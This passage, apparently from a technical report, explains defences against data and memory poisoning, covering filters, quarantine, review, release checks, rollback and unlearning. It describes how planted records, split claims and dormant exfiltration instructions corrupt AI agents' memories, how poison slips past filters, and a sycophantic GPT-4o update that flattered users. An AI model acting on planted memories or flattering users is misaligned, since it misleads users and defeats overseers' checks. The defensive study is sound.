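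This was a small test, with one pair of patients and one question. The system also retrieved records by counting the character changes needed to turn one question into another, which favoured genuine questions because the false ones also mentioned a second patient. Still, the two studies are consistent if the attack's success depends on how many genuine records are close to the target, as in kNN, rather than on how many the memory holds in total. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records. That is plausible for a patient whom staff have often asked about, but a newly admitted patient would have no genuine records for the system to retrieve instead of the false ones.

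Retrieving more records can make an agent more vulnerable to poisoning, whereas a larger k protects a kNN memory. When Sunil and colleagues raised the number of retrieved records from three to ten, with four attack queries, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% against GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% against Llama. The prompt still contained the genuine records, but it now also included false ones that had previously ranked too low to be retrieved.

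### Defences and their cost

Gao and colleagues tested defences against three kinds of planted content. The simplest is a single false record, such as one saying that a company's software now runs at a new address, when that address belongs to the attacker. The second is a false claim split over several records, each of which looks harmless. The third is an instruction that takes effect only on a certain occasion, such as one to send a copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address.

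| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success, all cases | Single false record | Split claim | Dormant instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Check consistency before storing | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Ask a language model before storing | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
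| Combination of several defences | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |

Combining source weighting, checks before storage and a filter for unusual records cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The filter in the last row made the agents much less useful and stopped almost no attacks, which shows that not every filter helps. A version adapted to the task did better, with attacks succeeding 30.5% of the time and ordinary accuracy at 93.2%.

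A consistency check catches a single false record well because the whole falsehood is present when the system stores it. Each part of a false claim split across several records can pass the same check, and so can an instruction that has no effect until the end of the month. But a split claim works only if the agent retrieves its parts together. This is probably why favouring reliable sources at retrieval cut the success of split claims by two-thirds, though it hardly affected the other attacks.

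Gao and colleagues measured the 0.6-point loss in ordinary accuracy on tasks without the planted record. The result is little evidence of how often a filter would refuse a true update that contradicts older records, such as a change of address. An agent that has to keep up with such changes could lose more.

Other tests of defences gave worse results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag attack queries. With a prompt written for the attack on health records, it caught 261 of the 270 queries in that attack, but none of the 225 aimed at the shopping and question-answering agents. With a general prompt, it caught 326 of all 495, but it also flagged 34 of 50 genuine queries on one of the two health databases, which would make the agent nearly useless there.

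Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score, based partly on the judgement of the same model that ran the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the genuine ones, so it stored no false records and learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were planted. Every accepted record had the highest possible score, so filtering on that score again at retrieval could not have separated the planted records from the genuine ones. Gao and colleagues later got better results when they tested this kind of defence on their own cases, where attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

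*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also finds that defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) only partly protect memories. Many of these defences check one piece of text at a time, so they can miss a claim split across several pieces.

An operator could instead give each user a separate memory. An attacker with an ordinary account could then no longer plant records for other users, although Dong and colleagues point out that someone who hijacked the victim's account still could. Users would also lose the benefit of each other's experience, and none of these studies measured that loss. Separate memories would not protect against a malicious web page that the user's own agent reads.

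Removing planted records can correct an agent's answers. When Gao and colleagues took the records out of the retrieved set and reran the corrupted tasks, the answer became correct in 95.7% of cases with a single false record, 88.9% with a split claim and 92.2% with a dormant instruction. But they already knew which records to remove, and an operator would first have to find them.

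## Deciding which examples to admit

Suppose a system collects 10,000 labelled examples in a day, and 1% of them are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Arrive | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Good examples | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |

With the filter, about 0.1% of the examples the system learns from are poisoned, down from 1%. But ten poisoned examples still get through each day, or 300 in a month, and an attacker may need only eight to overturn a vote of 15 neighbours. Of the 585 examples the filter refuses, 495 (85%) are good, because good examples outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate means refusing many of them.

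If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, only one poisoned example a day would get through, but the two filters together would reject about 965 good ones. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because an attacker who makes an example look ordinary may get it past both. An operator therefore gains more from checks that use different kinds of information. Checks that need little time or computation can run on every example, with the more demanding ones reserved for doubtful cases.

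### Limits and trust weights for each source

An operator can check who sent an example before examining its content. A limit of five examples a day per account would force the attacker above to use 20 accounts. It would hardly hinder someone with a single target, who needs only eight examples and can submit them from one account over two days. For a nearest-neighbour memory, a better rule is to count at most one vote per account among the k neighbours. Eight planted votes then require eight accounts, and honest users lose little.

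The operator can also give more weight to accounts with a good record. If reviewers have checked n of an account's labels and found r of them right, a simple estimate of its accuracy is

p = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

A new account starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.5, and an account with eight right labels out of eight reaches 0.9. When the choice is between two labels and accounts make their mistakes independently, the best weight for each account's vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the account's accuracy. This weight is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.2 at 90%, so one account with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%.

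Anyone, including an attacker, can earn such a weight by labeling easy messages correctly. Labeling eight ordinary messages correctly takes less than a minute, and the attacker can then use the account to submit a false label that matters. Under this weighting, new users' labels also count for nothing until a reviewer has checked some of them.

### Agreement with stored examples

Many wrong labels can be detected because they differ from the labels of similar examples. Wilson's editing rule removes such examples from a stored set, and an operator can apply the same test to each new example before storing it. Frénay and Hammer (2017), in *Label-Noise-Tolerant Classification for Streaming Data*, warn that such methods may remove too many examples and may do badly when some classes are much larger than others.

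Their own method admits every example but reduces the influence of suspicious ones. It represents each class by a few typical points, called prototypes, and estimates how often labels are wrong as it learns. Suppose a filter gives a message a 95% chance of being spam, 10% of labels are wrong, and a user clicks "not spam". The probability that the click is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

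The click then moves the "not spam" prototypes less than a third as far as it would if the method trusted every label.

Frénay and Hammer tested this by flipping labels at random. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the ordinary version of the method lost more than 10% of its accuracy, while the tolerant version lost hardly any on two of five datasets. With 10% of labels flipped, the tolerant version found 99% of the wrong labels on one dataset but only 27% on another. The method assumes that labels are equally likely to be wrong on every input, which may be roughly true of careless users' mistakes but not of a targeted attack.

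*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits agreement between neighbours. If a cluster holds 100 similar examples, an attacker who flips 51 of their labels changes the majority, and a model that goes by the majority then gets all 100 wrong. The model therefore gets about twice as many examples wrong as the attacker flipped, and small clusters take the fewest flips to control. The paper's defence also uses prototypes. It gives each one a radius and treats any example outside the radius of its nearest prototype as malicious. The paper reports that this found 80% of the flipped labels in the best case.

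### Agreement with the current model

A system that trains weights can make a similar check with its own predictions. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) proposes rejecting an example if the current model gives its label a probability below a threshold β. With β = 0.1, the filter rejects a "not spam" click on any message that the model gives less than a 10% chance of being legitimate. The paper recommends a separate rule for each class, because an attack on one class may barely change the overall error.

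They tested the rule on a model that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a stream of images. An attacker who supplied 10% of the stream tried to make the model confuse sixes and nines, and without a defence the error on those two digits rose from 12% to 25%. The threshold cancelled the effect completely and did no harm when there was no attack.

This is a small experiment, and the attacker did not design the poison to get past the filter. An attacker who knew the rule could submit examples whose labels the model gives a probability of 0.11. The filter would admit them, but they would still change the weights a lot because the prediction would be 0.89 away from the label. Collinge and colleagues expect their rule to force attackers into subtler and more persistent attacks. They also warn that too high a threshold makes the model less able to adapt when the data really changes.

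Their other defence admits every example. It runs two copies of the model, a fast one with a step size of 0.1 and a slow one with a step size of 0.0001, and mixes their answers. The system sets the weight of each copy by testing both on 200 clean examples. Before an attack, the fast copy had 92% of the weight. When an attacker began to supply 17% of the data, the fast copy's weight fell gradually to 8%, and it rose again once that copy had recovered. The operator doesn't have to know which examples are bad, but the system learns almost nothing new while the slow copy has most of the weight.

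### Why the refused examples tend to be new cases

An agreement check admits any label that matches the model's answer but may reject labels that contradict it, which include genuine corrections as well as poison. Suppose the daily intake contains 9,900 good examples and the model is right on 95% of them. Users' labels correct it on the other 495. A filter that rejects every contradiction would reject all 495, and the only good examples it admitted would be ones the model already got right.

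The model would have learned most from those corrections. In a logistic model, the size of a gradient step is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the label. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong, so the gaps are 0.01 and 0.95. The 495 corrections then make up only 5% of the good examples but account for 83% of their total gap.

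A threshold of 0.1 admits corrections where the model was unsure, but still rejects them where it was confidently wrong, as it may be when a new phishing campaign copies a bank's usual notices. Neighbour checks have the same weakness and would also reject the first shop receipt.

### Helpful users and trolls

A user's record can help distinguish a correction from a false label. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used simulated users' labels to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe chat messages. In most of their tests, half the users were helpers, who always labelled correctly, and the other half were trolls. The training set had about 200 messages, roughly ten from each user.

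The researchers split the data into parts and trained a model on all but one of them, then compared its predictions with users' labels on the part left out. They repeated this for every part, so each prediction came from a model that had not trained on that example. One method removed each example whose label differed from the prediction. Another removed all examples from any user with too many such disagreements. A third removed those users' examples first, then any remaining example whose label differed from the prediction.

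The researchers also tried a softer method, which gives each example the score

αf + (1 − α)g

where f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and the model gives a label a probability of only 0.3. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the example scores 0.6 and gets in. If they average 0.4, it scores 0.35 and stays out. A reliable user can therefore teach the system something it did not expect.

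The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages:

| Method | No trolls | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove disagreeing examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then disagreeing examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
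| Combined score for example and user | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove all troll examples, using the known answers | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Judging examples by both the user's record and the example itself worked best against most trolls. Against trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, removing users and then individual examples reduced the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge. The method caught 83% of the troll examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were not troll examples.

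Every filter in the table made results worse when the trolls sent only disguised unsafe messages and labeled them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because no other user had supplied such messages with the right label, so the model had no correct examples to counter the false ones. This matters for mail filters because spammers do something similar when they report their own spam as "not spam".

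The researchers also tried the combined score on 527 messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages made it easier to find the messages that crowdworkers considered bad. But these messages had no user labels, and the score came from a classifier that judged how safe each message was. The test therefore shows that people who send one bad message tend to send others, but not that they give false feedback.

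Several of the same people worked on the 2023 BlenderBot study by Xu and colleagues. Its most successful method relabelled all the bot's messages instead of choosing which users' labels to keep. Many rude users apparently still rated the bot honestly, so rejecting their labels would also have wasted good data. The 2022 error rates come from a model with 128 million weights, and a current language model would probably recognise more of the disguised messages.

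### Testing what an example does

Checks for wrong labels would not have stopped the attack on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues, whose messages really were spam. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam compared with good mail. Suppose an organisation has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "quorum" appears in ten good messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0, the least spam-like value. If 101 attack messages contain the word, it appears in 2.0% of spam and 0.2% of good mail, and its score rises to

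0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.002) = 0.91

The attackers did this to a whole dictionary at once. One version used 98,568 English words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from online newsgroups and did more damage because those words included slang and misspellings. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined, so a limit on message length might have stopped this version of the attack.

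Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message's effect before training on it, and called the test Reject On Negative Impact (RONI):

1. The system draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the mail it already has.
2. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. It counts how many good messages in the validation set the candidate causes the filter to misclassify.
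4. It repeats this with five different draws, averages the results, and refuses the candidate if the average loss is too large.

Training on any kind of dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more good messages on average, while training on ordinary spam added at most 4.4. A threshold between the two rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary ones. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The gap was also narrow, perhaps because one extra message can change a lot when a filter has only 20 others to learn from.

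RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) rejects training messages that make a spam filter less accurate on a set of validation messages. It failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. In one test with 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets. The harm appears only when the bid arrives, so the validation messages may not reveal it. A backdoor can pass for the same reason if no validation example contains the trigger.

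An attacker can also spread the harm over several examples. If a vote of 15 neighbours is unanimous, adding one false example doesn't change the answer, but adding eight flips it. Testing each example alone would miss this, so an operator should also test groups of similar examples.

A negative-impact test is less likely than an agreement filter to reject new kinds of example. The first shop receipt may be labelled differently from its nearest neighbours, but it does no measurable harm if the validation set contains nothing like it. The test can reject a correct example when the validation labels are out of date. If the user who decided to buy a house now welcomes property adverts, his new labels will raise the error on older adverts that he marked as spam. The validation set therefore has to be recent, and someone trusted has to check it, because an attacker could poison it too.

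The computation needed to test an example depends on the kind of system. RONI trains two small filters for each of five draws, so testing a day's intake of 10,000 examples would take up to 100,000 training runs. For a nearest-neighbour memory, the operator only has to recount the votes for validation inputs that have the new example among their neighbours. For a large network, repeated training is infeasible, but the dot product of the new example's gradient with a validation example's gradient gives a rough estimate of the new example's effect.

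### Quarantine until a second source confirms

An operator can quarantine the examples that fail these checks, rather than delete them, until another source supplies the same label. The checks would send 495 good and 90 poisoned examples to quarantine each day. Suppose the second source is right 90% of the time and the poisoned labels are false. It would confirm about 446 of the good examples and nine of the poisoned ones, raising the number of poisoned examples admitted each day from 10 to 19. Requiring two independent confirmations would release about 401 good examples and only one poisoned one.

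How strongly a second source confirms an example depends on how independent it is of the first. Another user's click is weak confirmation if the same attacker may control both accounts. A loan repayment or a paid reviewer's verdict is stronger because the attacker would find it much harder to supply.

Quarantine also delays corrections. If confirming a label takes two days and a phishing campaign lasts one, the correction arrives too late. A compromise is to apply an unconfirmed label immediately, but only for the person who gave it. The house-hunter then sees property adverts in his inbox straight away, and a spammer's false label affects only the spammer's own mail.

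Operators can hold back not only single examples but a whole update. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide to anomaly detection, advises operators to freeze updates when they detect unusual drift, and to require an analyst's approval before accepting a large change in what counts as normal. This is practical guidance rather than an experimental result, but it suits systems in which a delayed update does less harm than a bad one.

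### Human review

Reviewers can decide the cases that automatic checks leave open. At a minute each, the 585 refused examples would take them nearly ten hours a day. If they misjudge 5% of the examples, they would restore 470 of the good ones and let in four or five of the poisoned ones. Checking all 9,415 examples that the filter admitted, to find the ten poisoned ones, would take about 157 hours, so reviewers' time is better spent on the refused pile, even though most of it is good.

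Grouping similar examples saves more time. If 200 of the refused examples are near-copies of one new kind of spam, a reviewer can settle them with a single decision. A mistake then affects all 200, so a second reviewer should check large groups.

Reviewers who see only an input and its label will miss poisoned examples that are correctly labeled. A dictionary message, for instance, really is spam. Reviewers also need to see the impact test result and the sender's other examples.

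### Poison that moves the threshold

Poisoned examples can gradually shift a filter that learns what is normal from recently admitted data. Suppose the filter rejects any reading more than 10% above last week's average, and an attacker who controls the readings raises them by 9% a week. Each week's readings pass and become the standard for the next. After eight weeks they have nearly doubled, an increase the filter would have rejected if it had come in a single week.

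Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, demonstrated this on data from Abilene, a US research network. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from those patterns. To flood a victim with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without setting off the alarm, the attacker first added junk traffic along the same route. After retraining on that traffic, the detector treated large swings on the route as normal.

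Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker added 10% to the traffic on the route's links during a single week, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, an attack had a 50% chance of getting through. Before each retraining, the simulated operator removed all the anomalies that the previous week's detector had found, but that detector was already slightly poisoned.

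In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) made the detector harder to shift by replacing variance with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values affect less. This is the median distance of the values from their median. For 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 12 becomes 40, the standard deviation rises to 12.2, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. The new detector, which also had a new alarm threshold, let far fewer attacks through after poisoning and did about as well as the old one on clean data. But the median protects only while most of the values are uncorrupted, so it would not help in the example of the doubled readings.

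Another remedy is to limit what the attacker controls, as source limits do. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* calculates how far an attacker can shift a detector that compares each input with a moving average. It finds that poisoning works when the attacker is unconstrained, but suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult.

An operator can also compare the current model with a trusted copy from several months ago, where many small shifts would add up to one large difference. This shows that the model has changed, but not whether the cause was poisoning or a real shift in the data, since Hu and Duan proved that steady poisoning can produce the same data as a real shift. Drift detectors may also be open to attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied poisoning of malware classifiers paired with drift detectors because it was still unclear how such attacks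 affect the two together.

### Many accounts, one attacker

Source limits make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to use more accounts. But spammers can already create accounts by the thousand and hijack others, and a thousand accounts that each submit one label stay within any per-account limit.

Trust scores also fail if an attacker submits only one example from each account. The combined score that Ju and colleagues proposed relies on the average of a user's other examples, and these accounts have none. Hijacked accounts are worse because their real owners may have built up good records.

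An operator can look for accounts that act together by checking whether they label the same messages, but honest users may do this too. If each honest user labelled ten messages a month, chosen at random from 100,000, two users would share 0.001 labelled messages on average, so two accounts that shared five would almost certainly be connected. Real users don't choose at random. When a spam campaign reaches a thousand inboxes, hundreds of strangers may report the same message within an hour. A rule that treated them as one source would discard most of the evidence about a new campaign just when it was needed.

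### How much poison any learner can tolerate

No method of learning can make up for an unlimited share of malicious examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider an adversary who replaces each example with probability β by anything he or she likes, and who knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if

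β < ε/(1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, the malicious share must be below 9.1%. For 1%, it must be below 0.99%.

The proof uses two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In the first, a rare kind of message, A, is good mail and another rare kind, B, is spam. In the second, A is spam and B is good mail. Suppose the first situation has 1,000 honest examples of good mail, including 100 of kind A, and 1,000 honest examples of spam, including 100 of kind B. The attacker adds 100 B messages labelled good and 100 A messages labelled spam. Both kinds now appear equally often under both labels, exactly as they would if the attacker had made the corresponding additions in the second situation. However the learner classifies A and B, it will be wrong in at least one of the two situations, and the mistake will affect 10% of good mail or 10% of spam. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples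 under each label, which is 9.1%.

More data doesn't remove this limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples required grows quickly as the malicious share approaches the limit. If Δ is the distance to the limit, the requirement includes a term proportional to ε/Δ², so halving the distance quadruples that term. Random errors are much easier to deal with. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise? (2025)*, many learning algorithms can reach high accuracy when labels flip at random with any probability below 50%.

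In the daily intake, 1% of the examples are poisoned, so without a filter no learner could guarantee an error rate below about 1.01%. The filter reduces both the poisoned share and this limit to about 0.106%. The limit assumes the worst possible attack, and an actual attack may do less harm. A learner may also be unable to reach the limit. Kearns and Li show that a rule with close to the fewest possible disagreements with a large sample achieves error ε if the malicious share is below ε/4. At 1% poison, this guarantees only that the error is at most about 4%, and finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation. The calculation for the filter also treats the 495 refused examples as a random sample of good mail. If they are mostly new cases, the system will do worse on new cases than the figure suggests.

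The limit is much stricter for some systems that learn from only one kind of label, such as a filter that uses "not spam" clicks and ignores reports of spam. For rules that require a particular combination of features, chosen from n possible features, Kearns and Li prove that a learner that sees only examples that satisfy the rule, or only examples that don't, can tolerate a malicious share of less than ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10%, that is 0.1% instead of 9.1%. An operator who collects mostly complaints can therefore make the system harder to poison by also collecting answers confirmed to be right.

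## Releasing, checking and undoing an update

No filter keeps out every bad example, so an operator also needs to catch harmful updates before they reach everyone, and to reverse the ones that do. A careful release has six steps:

1. The operator saves the current version with everything that affects its answers: the weights or stored examples, the embedding model, k, and the rules for admitting and removing examples.
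2. The operator tests the new version on a fixed set of examples that trusted people have labelled, both as a whole and in small groups.
3. The new version runs beside the old one on live inputs, but users see only the old version's answers.
4. A small, randomly chosen share of users gets the new version.
5. The operator watches signals chosen in advance, each with a limit at which the release stops.
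6. The old version stays ready to run in case the operator has to go back to it.

### What overall accuracy can hide

Suppose 0.1% of a mail service's traffic consists of invoices from one supplier. A filter that used to deliver all of them starts putting all of them in the spam folder, and nothing else changes. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 95.0% to 94.9%. On a test set of 10,000 messages, the standard error is

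√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0022

so the measured accuracy can easily be 0.4 points too high or too low by chance. The supplier has lost every invoice, but the drop is only a quarter of that margin.

Testing the invoices as a separate group would reveal the failure, but a random set of 10,000 messages contains only about ten invoices. If the new version lost a fifth of the invoices instead of all of them, all ten would have an 11% chance of passing. The operator therefore has to collect extra examples of small groups. A version that gets 1% of a group wrong has only a 5% chance of getting 300 examples right in a row, so 300 correct answers are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

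Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an operator tests 200 groups and each healthy one has a 5% chance of looking worse by chance, the operator will see about ten false alarms per release. Retesting the flagged groups on fresh examples would reduce that to about one false alarm every two releases.

A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 releases a year, and an operator who keeps only versions that score higher on the same examples will keep some that scored higher by chance. The operator can add newly checked examples every month and report the results on them separately. The old examples then show what the system has forgotten, and the new ones show whether it has kept up with changes in the data.

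### Trying the new version on live traffic

Running two versions side by side can reveal errors in groups of messages that nobody thought to test. Suppose the mail service handles a million messages a day, including 1,000 of the supplier's invoices, and the two versions disagree on 5,000 messages. If the new version gets all the invoices wrong and the old version gets them right, the invoices make up a fifth of the disagreements, so a reviewer who reads 100 disagreements at random will see about 20 invoices. A random sample of 100 from all the day's messages would probably contain none.

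This doubles the computation, and it can't show how users would react to answers they never see. It is also harder with agents, because two versions can't both send the same email or change the same record, so the new version has to act in a simulation.

Releasing the new version to 1% of users limits the harm from anything the earlier tests missed. About ten invoices a day would go astray instead of 1,000. But if users report a third of them, the operator gets only three or four reports a day, which are easy to overlook. A small release is better at revealing common changes, such as the fall in code edits that Cursor's engineers noticed in Composer.

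These steps are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger appears in neither the test set nor the live traffic. An attacker can keep the trigger out of the live traffic by waiting until the release is complete before using it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

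OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

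Testing each change separately can easily miss this kind of combined effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.05 less than an honest one, and each of three changes raises its score by 0.03. The honest answer still scores 0.02 higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher after any two.

The combined update also generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged those A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just used as a training reward, so high ratings were weak evidence that the answers had improved.

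Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them to the update before OpenAI noticed the problem, but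 it would also have produced fewer complaints.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

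These accounts are good evidence that the release tests missed a serious fault. The evidence that ratings helped cause it is weaker, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

### Records that make tracing possible

OpenAI knew which release to undo. An operator who discovers a few wrong answers months later has to find the examples behind them, which requires records from the time. For each example, the operator should keep:

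- the original input, the label, when it arrived, and which account or reviewer supplied it
- the checks it passed and the version of the rules that admitted it
- the version of the system that produced the answer, if the label was a reaction to one
- every saved version that stored the example or trained on it

A nearest-neighbour system can also record which stored examples it used for each answer. At 15 examples per answer and eight bytes per example number, a million answers a day take 120 megabytes of storage. If eight of the 15 examples behind a wrong answer came from the same account, the operator can list everything else that account submitted, then every answer that the account's examples influenced.

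When an update trains the model's weights, the operator should also save the order of the examples, the settings and the random seed so engineers can repeat the training run. These records show which versions trained on a suspicious example, but not how much it contributed to a particular answer.

### Deleting from a memory

Deleting a stored example removes its vote completely. Doerrich and colleagues deleted stored examples of chest X-rays and skin lesions, either at random or starting with those that had contributed most to correct answers. Accuracy fell only slightly, even after they had deleted nearly all of them. An operator can therefore often delete all of a suspicious account's examples, not just the proven bad ones, without losing much accuracy. This is riskier when there are many rare classes, because the deleted examples may be the only ones a class has.

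Some effects of a bad example can remain after the operator deletes it:

- If the operator chose k by counting errors on the stored data, the bad example may have changed the choice.
- An editing rule may have removed correct examples because bad ones outvoted them, and deleting the bad ones doesn't bring these back.
- In a method like IB3, the bad label may have damaged the records of good examples nearby.
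- The system may have stored its own wrong answers as labels. If one bad example let 700 unreported copies of a spam message into inboxes, deleting it leaves 700 more wrong labels.

To remove the first three effects, the operator can restore a memory saved before the first bad example and reprocess everything that arrived since, in the original order, without the bad examples. This needs no training, and the embeddings already exist. Labels that came from reactions to wrong answers can't be recreated, because nobody knows what users would have done if they had seen the right answers. The operator can quarantine these labels until someone has checked them.

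### Rolling back or retraining the weights

Restoring an earlier version of the weights removes everything the model has learned since. In the earlier example, the filter admitted 9,405 good and ten poisoned examples a day. Rolling back 30 days would remove the effect of 300 poisoned examples, along with what the model had learned from about 282,000 good ones.

The operator can recover much of this by retraining the old version on the good examples. Retraining is harder for a system like Cursor's, which can't properly train on reactions to last month's versions.

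Rollback also requires a saved version from before the poisoning began. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.3 billion weights takes 2.6 gigabytes, so saving a version every five hours for a year would take about 4.6 terabytes. An operator can save space by keeping every version for a month and only one per week after that. Some older versions are still needed because a backdoor may go unnoticed for months.

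If no clean version exists, the operator can retrain from scratch without the bad data, but this works only if they find nearly all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, researchers identified 80% of the manipulated data, and retraining without it did not remove the harm. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the remaining poison puts the trigger back into the new model. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the operator found 80% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough in those experiments.

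### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, using a fraction of the computation needed for retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

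In one experiment, they poisoned either 750 or 1,250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 to make the model less accurate in general. The table shows its accuracy on test images after several of the treatments:

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses a teacher and a student model | 85.5% | 84.2% |
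| Continue training only the last layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reverse the gradient steps for the poisoned images | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Three of the methods left the model less accurate than doing nothing would have. Reversing the gradient steps reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes, perhaps because the poisoned images had correct labels, so unlearning them also made the model unlearn right answers.

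Continuing to train on clean images came close to full retraining here, but it usually failed against attacks on particular images. Another method, SCRUB, partly removed one kind of poison from a text classifier but did nothing against targeted attacks. No method matched retraining across the different attacks.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In the earlier spam filter, changing the weight for the unusual reference number would be a move in such a direction.

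Standard privacy tests can miss these failures. Such a test checks whether the model's loss on a deleted example is still suspiciously low, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues built a more sensitive test by adding slight random noise to some training images and keeping a record of it. After unlearning, they computed for each image

(g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image's pixels. If the model retains no trace of the noise, these values average zero. The test showed that traces remained after every method. An operator can run it only if the noise was in the data before training, so it is more useful for choosing an unlearning method in advance than for checking the removal of an attacker's poison.

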